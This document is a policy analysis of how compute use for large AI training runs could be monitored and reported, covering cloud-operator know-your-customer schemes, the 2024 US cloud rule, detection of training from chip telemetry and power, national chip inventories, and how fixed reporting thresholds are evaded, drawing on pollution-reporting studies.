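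| Power draw, traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working on one task | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Load on each chip's processor and memory (not all operators collect this) | How hard each chip is working | Only by changing the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model settings (operators do not normally collect these) | What the customer is computing | Not applicable |

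Chip-hours are the most useful record for a threshold counted in operations, because operators already need them for billing. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs

989 × 10^12 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour.

A run of 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers, or 14 million with 8-bit numbers. If a customer has rented only 5 million, the operator can rule out such a run on its own machines. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 16-bit run would take about 70 million hours. Heim and colleagues give an example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, but that number of chips looks too high, since about 38,000 would be enough at 16 bits.

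An operator can improve on the billing figure by reading the counters inside each chip, which record how many instructions the chip has carried out. The count is still only an upper limit for any one training run, because the customer may have used some of the operations for something else.

The pattern of use can also help operators recognise a large training run. Two thousand small jobs can take as many chip-hours as one large run, but their network traffic differs. In a large run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange results in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet, whereas a company that serves a chatbot to the public has messages going in and out all day.

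### What stays hidden

An operator would need to read the customer's code and data to learn about a model's training data or safety tests, and Heim and colleagues reject letting operators do this.

The customer's purpose is almost as hard to establish. An operator can ask what the computing is for but may be unable to check the answer, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Training a model and running one for millions of users both take a great many chips, so the number of chips alone doesn't show which the customer is doing. Some operators also sell "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of the hardware to keep a customer's data secret even from the operator.

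An operator also cannot see what its customer rents elsewhere. If a customer splits the 70 million H100-hours equally among three operators, each sees about 23 million, fewer than the 28 million the run would need even at peak speed. All three could truthfully report that no 16-bit run of 10^26 operations had taken place on their machines. Egan and Heim want operators to share information about such customers, but note that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

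Customers have good reasons to keep their computing use secret. Someone who sees only a customer's chip-hours can tell that it has started a large project, and some of the largest cloud operators develop models that compete with their customers' own. The operators already hold these records, so the main new risk from a reporting duty is that the authority leaks or misuses them. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could give the authority summary figures on request and keep the details confidential unless an investigation needs them. They add that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals, whereas the customers in question are large companies.

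Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove something about its work without revealing the rest. For example, a protected part of the chip could confirm that the customer had run a particular safety test and sign the result so that the operator or the authority could trust it. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated such methods in commercial use.

### The case for operators as intermediaries

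Egan and Heim model their proposal on banking rules. American banks must identify their customers, look more closely at risky ones and report suspicious activity to the government. Under the proposal, cloud operators would do much the same for customers who use more than a set amount of compute. The initial threshold would be roughly the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

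The operator would convert each customer's chip-hours into operations and start its checks before the customer reached the threshold. It would then:

- obtain the company's registration documents and the names of its directors, and identify anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it
- check this information against government registers
- ask in general terms what the computing is for
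- watch for use that does not fit the answer, such as signs of training from a customer that said it would only run a finished model
- report customers who match a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government

Signs of a high-risk customer could include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models needed. The operator would keep records on every customer above the threshold but routinely report only the high-risk ones, so the government would not automatically receive a list of all large training runs.

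Egan and Heim argue mainly that rented computing is easier to control than exported chips, because an operator can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot call back an exported chip. The scheme would also give officials early notice of who is working at the largest scale. They concede that it would miss some dangerous models that need little compute, such as tools that could help design chemical weapons.

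The banking comparison also shows the risks of weak enforcement and high compliance costs. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Compliance has since become expensive. By one estimate, financial crime checks cost US institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a scheme for compute to cost far less because it would apply to a handful of customers who spend tens of millions of dollars on a model. More customers would be covered as more companies reached the threshold, so they want the government to review the threshold regularly.

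Heim and colleagues go further and propose that operators check what AI developers tell the government. A developer would declare what it planned to run, and the operator would compare the declaration with its own records. If a developer said it had trained ten small models but the records suggested one large one, the operator would ask for an explanation and, if necessary, refer the case to the authority. An operator could also refuse to start a reportable run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

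This would fill a gap left by Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report their own training runs but did not provide a way to verify the reports. Both papers discuss extending the duties to companies that train models in their own data centres, but such a company would be checking itself. Customers could also move to countries without these rules, and Heim and colleagues accept that the scheme would need other governments to join.

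### Telling training from other work

The operator can check a developer's declaration only if it can recognise training. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited research in which classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They warned that the result might not hold in a commercial data centre, since researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if an operator had to report every suspected run to a regulator.

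Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026) reports a newer test, with 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The researchers read the chips' built-in counters, such as those for power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their classifier told training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. Accuracy fell on some workloads that the researchers had deliberately disguised.

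About 62 per cent of the runs in that test were training, probably a much higher share than an operator with many small customers would see. If only 100 of an operator's 10,000 jobs were training, the same error rates would produce 99 correct alarms and about 300 false ones. The operator could avoid most of the false alarms by checking only customers with enough chips for a reportable run. But the test used at most eight chips at a time, so it does not show how well the method works on clusters of thousands of chips.

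The operator can read these counters for its customers, but an authority that distrusts the operator would want its own measurements. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200 chip, which recorded current ten million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks, a classifier separated training, running a finished model, and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the quieter period when the chip updates the model's parameters. Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would take considerable work, so the method may suit inspections better than routine reports.

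A meter for the whole site would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from the rhythm of a site's electricity use. During training, the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls each time. The method detected at least 96 per cent of openly conducted training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases, but only on simulated data. It needs at least two readings a second, so an ordinary electricity bill would not be detailed enough. Other equipment that switches on and off in a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms.

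Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have since provided one for a simulated site, but nobody knows whether the rate would be the same at a real data centre. For now, an operator could reasonably use such methods to decide which customers to question, but an alarm would be weak evidence that a customer had broken a rule.

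### The American proposal of January 2024

On 29 January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify all their foreign customers and to report those who trained certain large AI models.

The two duties came from different presidents (Arnold & Porter, 2024). President Trump ordered the customer checks in Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. He wanted to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden added the AI reports in Executive Order 14110.

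A cloud company would have had to check every foreign customer, however small. The 2021 order listed the required information, including the customer's name and address, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses used to reach the account. Companies would have had a year after the final rule to set up their checks, according to Mondaq (2024).

A training run became reportable if a foreign customer used the service to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Morrison Foerster thought this could cover every sufficiently large model. BIS planned to publish the exact technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. Until then, under Executive Order 14110, a run had to both use more than 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A foreign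 customer's 146-day run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 H100s would not have been reportable, because the cluster had at most two-fifths of the required speed.

Under the order, each report was to include, at a minimum, the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. A cloud company might not have known that a customer was training such a model, so BIS asked the public for "red flags" that should lead a company to presume it, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Chip-hours and cluster size would have been obvious candidates, since the company already knew both.

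The broad identity checks drew the strongest objections. Critics said they would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive; Heim and colleagues cite a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications as an example. A foreign customer renting one small server for a website would have to give the same personal details as a company with 20,000 chips, and might prefer a provider in another country. This objection is strong if the aim is to monitor AI training, because a compute threshold would exempt almost all of these customers. Heim and colleagues do not defend the broader checks and limit their own scheme to customers with very large amounts of compute.

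Cloud companies also worried about having to judge what their customers were doing. i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, asked BIS in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) to let operators rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. This would spare operators from investigating customers and make it easier to punish a customer that lied in writing. But if operators relied on these statements alone, their reports would no longer be an independent check. BIS could have let operators accept a statement unless their own billing records contradicted it.

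BIS took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and BIS does not appear to have made it final since. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the AI reports, but not his own 2021 order, which is the basis for the customer checks, so BIS could still finalise the rule. BIS now obtains some of the same information through the November 2026 rule, which requires chip sellers to ask foreign data centres about their customers.

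The proposal would not have covered American customers, because it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign parties during a national emergency. A scheme that also covered American customers, as Heim and colleagues recommend, would need another legal basis.

### Data centres that report because of their size

In the European Union, owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy performance every year. The first reports were due by 15 May 2024. According to a description quoted by Heim and colleagues, the reports include energy consumption, installed power, data traffic, the amount of data stored and processed, and the use of waste heat and renewable energy. They do not include the number of AI chips or the operations those chips performed.

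The threshold is low compared with those for AI training. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10.2 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts is enough for 49 servers, or 392 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would perform 4.9 × 10^24 operations in a year, about half the amount at which a developer must notify the European Commission of a training run. The energy scheme probably therefore covers nearly every European site that could complete such a run within a year, along with many that have no AI chips, such as a bank's data centre.

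The threshold could still miss some well-known models. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures cited by Ansari. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, so a data centre built only for this run could have been well below the threshold.

The Energy Information Administration, the US federal energy statistics agency, regularly surveys a sample of commercial buildings. This helps it estimate national energy use, but not the use of each data centre. In early 2024 it also ordered cryptocurrency miners, whose sites resemble data centres, to report their electricity use. Miners sued because the agency had used an emergency procedure to avoid the usual public comment. Within weeks, the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

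Under a November 2026 plan, Malaysia would collect figures on both chip imports and power use. The Vanguard USA's brief account of the plan does not mention a minimum size, a start date or how often data centres would have to report. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that he had set up a task force to tighten data centre rules (Fortune, 2025).

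It will matter whether Malaysia asks for the power a data centre has requested or the power it uses. In June 2025 the country's data centres were using 603 megawatts, only 47 per cent of the 1,276 megawatts they had declared as their maximum demand, according to w.media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025). An estimate of computing capacity based on declared demand could have been more than twice what was in operation. The national energy commission suspected that some of the applications were speculative.

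### What megawatts reveal about training

Even an accurate power reading is consistent with a wide range of compute. The table shows how much compute 10 megawatts could support in a year with three generations of Nvidia hardware. The figures are based on 40 per cent utilisation and on eight-chip servers drawing their maximum power, which is about 6.5 kilowatts for the A100, 10.2 for the H100 and 14.3 for the B200.

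| How the site uses 10 megawatts | Chips | Training operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A100s training with 16-bit numbers | 12,300 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| H100s training with 16-bit numbers | 7,800 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| B200s training with 16-bit numbers | 5,600 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| B200s training with 8-bit numbers | 5,600 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| H100s running finished models for customers | 7,800 | None |

The B200s training with 8-bit numbers perform more than six times as many operations as the A100s for the same electricity. The figures would vary further if utilisation differed between sites, because chips that are waiting for data still use power. The last site does no training, but its electricity bill could be the same.

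Cooling and other equipment add to the uncertainty if the meter covers the whole building. A site drawing 10 megawatts has about 9.1 megawatts for computing if this equipment uses 10 per cent as much power as the computers, but only about 6.7 if it uses 50 per cent as much.

Information about the chips would narrow the range considerably. If Malaysia knew that a site had imported 5,600 B200s and was drawing about 10 megawatts, it could rule out the older hardware and conclude that most of the chips were probably in use. It would still have to ask the operator whether the operator's customers were training models.

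## Can chip and cloud reports be added up into an account of compute use?

An authority could combine reports from chip makers, shippers and data centres to estimate how much computing a country can do in a year. It could not tell from the total whether a particular training run took place. The estimate would also be less certain than one for fuel, because computing does not use up chips the way burning uses up fuel.

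### A chip and a gallon of gasoline

A gallon of gasoline burns once and releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, whoever buys it. Most buyers burn it soon after purchase, so a year's sales closely predict that year's emissions.

The number of operations a chip performs in its lifetime depends on how it is used and how long it lasts. An H100 that works with 16-bit numbers at 20 per cent utilisation for three years performs about 1.9 × 10^22 operations. One that works with 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent for six years performs 1.5 × 10^23, eight times as many. Both lifespans are realistic. The *Methodology* for estimating chip sales from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's AI computing power from public sources, gives a likely range of three to six years. A third H100 might wait months for installation and then run a chatbot until it wore out, without doing any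 training.

Refrigerants are a closer comparison to chips than gasoline is, because a refrigerant can stay in an air conditioner for years after it is sold. But it can escape only once, so the quantity sold still limits the eventual release, whereas a chip's total work is limited only by how long the chip lasts.

| | Fuel | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Gallon or cubic foot, convertible into tons of carbon dioxide | Chip, convertible into operations per second |
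| Lifetime | Burns once | About three to six years |
| Number of suppliers | Many refiners, importers and gas companies | A handful of large chip designers, most of which use the same foundry |
| Resale | Only before use | At any time, and the owner can also rent the chip out by the hour |
| Link from sale to use | Nearly fixed by chemistry | A ceiling on use, with no minimum |

The ceiling is still useful. Even if its chips ran at peak speed all year, a firm would need about 3,200 H100s to perform 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, or 1,600 with 8-bit numbers. An authority with complete ownership records could rule out such a run on any smaller set of chips. It would then have to ask the remaining owners how they had used their chips.

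### Counting the chips

The first step is to keep a running count of chips in the country:

chips at year end = chips at the start + production + imports − exports − retirements

Suppose a country starts the year with 800,000 H100s and makes none. It imports 300,000 and exports 60,000, and owners scrap 40,000. It ends the year with a million.

An authority would need several kinds of firm to fill in this equation and turn the result into operations.

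| Term | Who could report it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the start | Data centre operators, in a first national count | Small or forgotten sites |
| Production | Foundries and packagers for the number, designers for the model | Some chips fail later tests |
| Imports and exports | Server makers, distributors and other shippers | Unreported shipments, and chips inside finished servers |
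| Retirements | Owners | Large, since few owners have to tell anyone |
| Peak speed | Designers | A factor of two between 8-bit and 16-bit work |
| Time in use | Cloud and data centre operators | Delays in installation, and idle periods |
| Utilisation | Operators that read the chips' counters, and developers | Large, since it varies with the workload |

Production should be the most accurate figure, because packagers handle every finished accelerator and count them for their own invoices. Exports are harder to count, since the United States usually receives no report of shipments to close allies. If the country in the example missed a tenth of its exports, its count would be 6,000 chips too high. That is about three-quarters of the number of H100s needed to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year at 40 per cent utilisation.

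Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, so the stock of chips depends only on production and retirements. Epoch AI's estimates also leave out retirements, which matters little while the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI thinks the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year, chips more than three years old would make up only about 4 per cent of all those ever sold. If total sales to date grew by only 20 per cent a year, the share would be 58 per cent, and an authority that ignored retirements could count more than twice the true stock if those older chips had been retired. Reports from owners therefore become more important as growth slows.

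### From chips to operations

The second step multiplies the number of chips by peak speed, utilisation and time, as for a single cluster. For a million H100s working with 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation all year, this gives

10^6 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^28 operations,

enough for some 125 runs of 10^26. With 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the same chips could do about 250 such runs. At 20 per cent utilisation and 16 bits they could do 62.

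One training run of 10^26 operations is 0.8 per cent of the 16-bit total. An authority would have to know the total to better than 1 per cent to detect an undeclared run, and no figure in the calculation, except perhaps chip production, is likely to be that accurate. If true utilisation were 44 per cent instead of the assumed 40, the total would rise by the equivalent of 12 such runs. The total also does not separate training from other work.

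The time term must also account for changes in the number of chips. If a country goes from one million chips in January to three million in December at a steady pace, it has had two million on average. Multiplying the December figure by a full year would overstate the possible operations by half. Delivery dates help, but a delivered chip may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing its hardware took about three months, and later said it took weeks.

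A meter inside each chip could replace the estimates of utilisation and time with a count. The H100 already has counters, but its makers intended them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that an owner might want to falsify. Purpose-built meters would be harder to cheat, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one. Until then, authorities would have to rely on what operators and developers report.

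### Matching the reports

Comparing reports about the same chips can reveal more than adding them up. If a seller reports delivering 100,000 H100s to a cloud operator, and the operator reports 95,000 in its data centres, the other 5,000 may be awaiting installation, faulty, resold or missing. The authority can then ask the operator about those 5,000 chips, which it could not have identified from a national total.

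The next comparison is between the operator's records and the developer's declaration. Over a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours, and the operator reports that one developer rented 400 million of them. The developer declares a single run of 10^26 operations, which would take about 70 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision. The other 330 million or so still need to be explained.

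A large remainder would be normal. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development, including training, and about half to run models for customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the developer in the example followed the same pattern, it would use 200 million hours to serve customers and 130 million for experiments. An undeclared run of 70 million hours could easily be among those experiments. The operator might notice thousands of chips working on one job for weeks, so the authority would do better to ask it about the developer's largest jobs than about the yearly total.

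The comparison works only if firms report the same things in the same way. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, while that of Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, ends in early November, so Epoch AI has to assume that each company sold at a constant rate within a period to spread its sales across calendar quarters. A reporting rule could avoid this by setting common dates. It could also require firms to give the model of each chip and a common identifier for each company. The authority would also need reports from abroad, because a developer can rent chips in several countries for one AI model.

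### Counting the same chip several times

A single chip can appear in the reports of its foundry, designer, server maker, owner and user, so adding the reports together can count it several times. Natural gas reports have a similar overlap, because a distributor and a factory may both report the same carbon. With chips, the overlap can involve more companies, because they rent computing power from one another. Microsoft rents some from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Nvidia's cloud service mostly uses chips that Nvidia has sold to others and then rented back.

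In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If Nvidia reported those chips as sold, SpaceXAI as owned and Anthropic as used, adding the three reports would count the same chips three times and give a total equivalent to about 900,000 H100s.

An authority can avoid this by adding up reports from only one stage, such as production or ownership, and using the others as checks. For use, each company could report

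compute available = own chips + chips rented from others − chips rented to others

When the authority adds up the reports from all companies, the rented amounts cancel and the total equals the chips that the companies own. If the amounts do not cancel, a company has left out a contract or described it differently from the other party. Both sides of every rental must report for this to work, so a threshold that exempted small cloud companies would leave gaps.

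Some cases need their own rule, such as Microsoft running OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers. Counting this work under OpenAI might raise OpenAI's compute by about a quarter. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the machines, so a rule could reasonably assign the compute to Microsoft, as long as the rule did not also count it under OpenAI.

Mistakes of this kind happen even in a single set of accounts. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data reports that in April 2026 the organisation found it had listed the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips separately without fully removing them from the category "Other". This had added the equivalent of about a million H100s, or 5 per cent, to the world total. There appears to be no official equivalent of the Greenhouse Gas Inventory for compute that an authority could use to check such a total.

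### What outsiders know about sales

Epoch AI's estimates show how much anyone can learn without mandatory reports. They express capacity in H100 equivalents, so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, more than half of them that year. Epoch AI expects the ranges in *AI Chip Sales* to contain the true figure nine times out of ten. For most chips and periods, the top of the range is about twice the bottom.

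For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides reported revenue among chip models using the company's statements to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price. For example, $100 billion of revenue at $25,000 a chip means 4 million chips. Nvidia's chief executive gave those revenue and sales figures for the H100 and its successor, the H200, outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the same sales is 4.3 million. The match is weaker evidence for the method than it would otherwise be, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions partly to fit Nvidia's figure. For the newer Blackwell chips, Epoch AI's estimate is 2.54 million, about 15 per cent below Nvidia's figure of 3 million.

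The method is less certain for chips that a company designs for itself. Google buys its tensor processing units, or TPUs, from Broadcom, which has them made by TSMC. Epoch AI infers Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, then estimates the price of a chip from the cost of materials and Broadcom's profit margin. In January 2026 it changed its assumptions about which TPU models Broadcom had delivered and when. This raised its estimate of the number of chips by 5 per cent and its estimate of their computing power by 36 per cent. An official report that gave the number of chips but not the model would leave the same uncertainty about computing power.

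The largest correction concerned Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip. Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million of them, mainly from what it knew about two large Amazon sites. In February 2026, Amazon said in one sentence of an earnings release that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted that figure, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data. Its first estimate had been 1.8 times as high, which suggests that even a brief mandatory report could improve the account considerably.

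Sales also exceed the number of chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter. If it takes two, the figure falls to 12 million. At 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, the larger stock could perform about 4.0 × 10^29 operations a year and the smaller one 3.0 × 10^29. The difference, which is due entirely to uncertainty about installation time, is enough for a thousand training runs of 10^26 operations each.

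### What outsiders know about owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI infers each company's share of Nvidia's chips from analysts' estimates, the companies' capital spending and Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. A national authority could not use these figures as a national account, because American companies own data centres in many countries and Epoch AI does not track which country the chips are in.

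The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Google and Meta own theirs but need much of it for other work, such as choosing advertisements, and Google also rents chips to other companies. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 show how much this matters.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, middle estimate | 90 per cent range |
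|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, probably because at the time it mostly used its own data centres, which outsiders can observe. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are much wider because their parent companies do not publish how they divide their chips. OpenAI's range is in between. It disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, but Epoch AI had to estimate which chips used that power.

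The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or between 38 and 51 per cent of the computing power then running. Epoch AI thinks the true share was probably below half. An authority that received reports only from these five developers could miss more than half of the world's AI compute, including chips that rank social media posts or run smaller companies' models. This would matter less if the authority wanted to follow only the largest training runs, which these developers are best able to carry out.

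### Counting data centres from above

Outsiders can also start from buildings. Epoch AI looks for large data centres in satellite images, building permits and company statements. It counts the cooling units outside each one and uses their type, size and number of fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. Since nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, this indicates the power available to them. It then divides by the power each chip needs:

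number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of the other equipment

The result depends on the chip model, which Epoch AI often has to infer from the site's opening date and the chips its owner was buying.

Estimating power from cooling equipment gave 210.5 megawatts for a Google building in Omaha, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and first got 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres reports that an estimate of the electrical power supplied to a site's computers should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

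Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* database covers 99 sites. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 45 per cent of the world's operating AI compute, with a range of 30 to 78 per cent. A year earlier, it covered 13 American sites, which accounted for about 15 per cent of the chips delivered. The researchers can still overlook smaller sites, and some Amazon buildings have no cooling fans visible from above.

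Satellite images can show that a company has built a site it did not declare, so they would be a good check on mandatory reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also recommends them for this purpose, since permits and company statements are not reliable enough alone. Its author worked on Epoch AI's project, so the two assessments are not independent. Images show little about how a site is used, however. Epoch AI often cannot establish who rents a site or how much of it they rent, and the sites it tracks typically draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their maximum power because of idle time and maintenance.

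### How few suppliers would have to report

Five designers accounted for nearly all the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked* graphic, which uses Epoch AI's measure, gives Nvidia 2.96 million H100 equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the total it covers. Google follows with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. These shares give a score of about 4,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration, far above the 1,410 for cloud services. Designers outside Epoch AI's database probably account for less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

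Nvidia's share here is well below the 86 per cent that Akimitsu reports. In-house chips probably explain most of the difference, because excluding Google's and Amazon's chips would raise Nvidia's share for the quarter to 89 per cent.

These in-house chips are now too numerous to leave out of a reporting rule. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google's TPUs have the computing power of almost 4 million H100s (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips add the equivalent of about 900,000 more. Together they make up roughly a quarter of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold or delivered by the end of 2025.

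The number of chips that cloud companies design for their own use weakens the case for asking sellers to report, but it weakens the case for asking manufacturers much less. Google's TPUs pass from TSMC through Broadcom, and TSMC also makes Amazon's chips. A manufacturer like TSMC or a supplier like Broadcom could report deliveries without relying on the company that will use the chips. Such reports would be valuable in Google's case because Google designs the chips, owns them, rents them out and trains models on them.

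A reporting duty on TSMC would still leave out chips that Chinese foundries make for Chinese designers. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at the equivalent of about 530,000 H100s, around 5 per cent of the world's sales that year. Until recently, many of the processors in Huawei's chips came from TSMC. The gap is small but would grow if China expanded its own production. Ansari expects manufacturing to stay concentrated enough to support hardware controls for only a limited time. That favours reports over new meters inside chips, because TSMC and the packagers could start reporting from records they already keep.

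Requiring reports from the largest chip owners would also give wide coverage from few reports. Five companies hold 71 per cent of the computing power, more than Nvidia's share of the quarter's shipments, and they can report which chips are running and who rents them. The duty would have to apply to large owners whether or not they rent out their chips, because a rule aimed only at cloud companies would miss Meta, which owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute but has no cloud business.

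## What do fixed thresholds miss?

Firms may rearrange their activity to stay below a fixed threshold, and the threshold may become outdated as technology changes. Most of the evidence on how firms behave comes from pollution and banking rules, because no AI reporting duty has run long enough to provide any. The second problem mainly affects compute thresholds. A ton of carbon dioxide does about as much harm as it did in 2010, but developers can train a much better model with 10^25 operations than they could a few years ago.

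### Factories that dropped off the register

The Toxics Release Inventory is an older EPA programme that makes factories publish how much of certain chemicals they release. A factory with at least ten full-time employees must report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The threshold is based on how much of the chemical a factory handles, not how much it releases. If a factory cuts such use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, it no longer has to report that chemical, even if it releases as much as before.

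Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much of the apparent fall in pollution came from factories that had merely stopped reporting. She used data from Massachusetts, where factories also report how much of each chemical they use and can explain why they stopped reporting one. Factories stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times between 1990 and 1999, according to an earlier version of her study in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). They gave a reason in about a third of these cases, and two-thirds of the time it was that they still used the chemical but in amounts below the threshold. Bennear predicted the missing reasons from each factory's industry, chemical use and past releases.

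Nobody knows how much these factories released after they stopped reporting, so she tried three assumptions.

| Assumed releases after a factory dropped below the threshold | Fall in on-site releases, 1990 to 1999 |
|---|---|
| None, as the register implies | 76 per cent |
| Falling at the average rate for reporting factories | 68 per cent |
| Unchanged from the last report | 43 per cent |

The last assumption is the basis for Bennear's main finding, that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline may come from factories that no longer had to report. Counting only the factories that gave a reason lowers that figure to about 15 per cent. The assumption does have some support. In the 287 cases where a factory later resumed reporting, it released slightly more on average than in its last report, though factories that return to the register may not be typical.

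Factory rankings were distorted more than the overall trend. In the worst case, 45 per cent of factories were in the wrong quarter of the ranking. Two-thirds of those in the cleanest quarter were misplaced, compared with 24 per cent of those in the dirtiest. A low reported total is therefore weak evidence that a factory is clean.

Factories close to the threshold were more likely to drop below it, but this would also happen if their chemical use varied by chance, so the study does not establish that they did it on purpose. The authority loses the same information whether the drop is deliberate or due to chance.

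### Power stations inside and outside the programme

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, looked for deliberate responses to the greenhouse gas programme. Using data on 2,055 power plants from 2004 to 2018, they compared plants that had to report with plants that did not, before and after the programme began. This comparison isolates the programme's effect if other changes, such as cheaper gas or a recession, affected both groups equally. Emissions data already existed for all the plants but were hard to find and use, so the programme mainly made the figures more visible.

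Reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide per unit of electricity by about 7 per cent relative to the others, and some of them switched from coal or oil to gas. But where a company owned both reporting and exempt plants, emission rates at its exempt plants rose by 25 per cent in one calculation and 56 per cent in another, compared with plants owned by companies that did not report at all. There was no significant change across all of a company's plants. The paper concludes that companies moved emissions to plants outside the programme.

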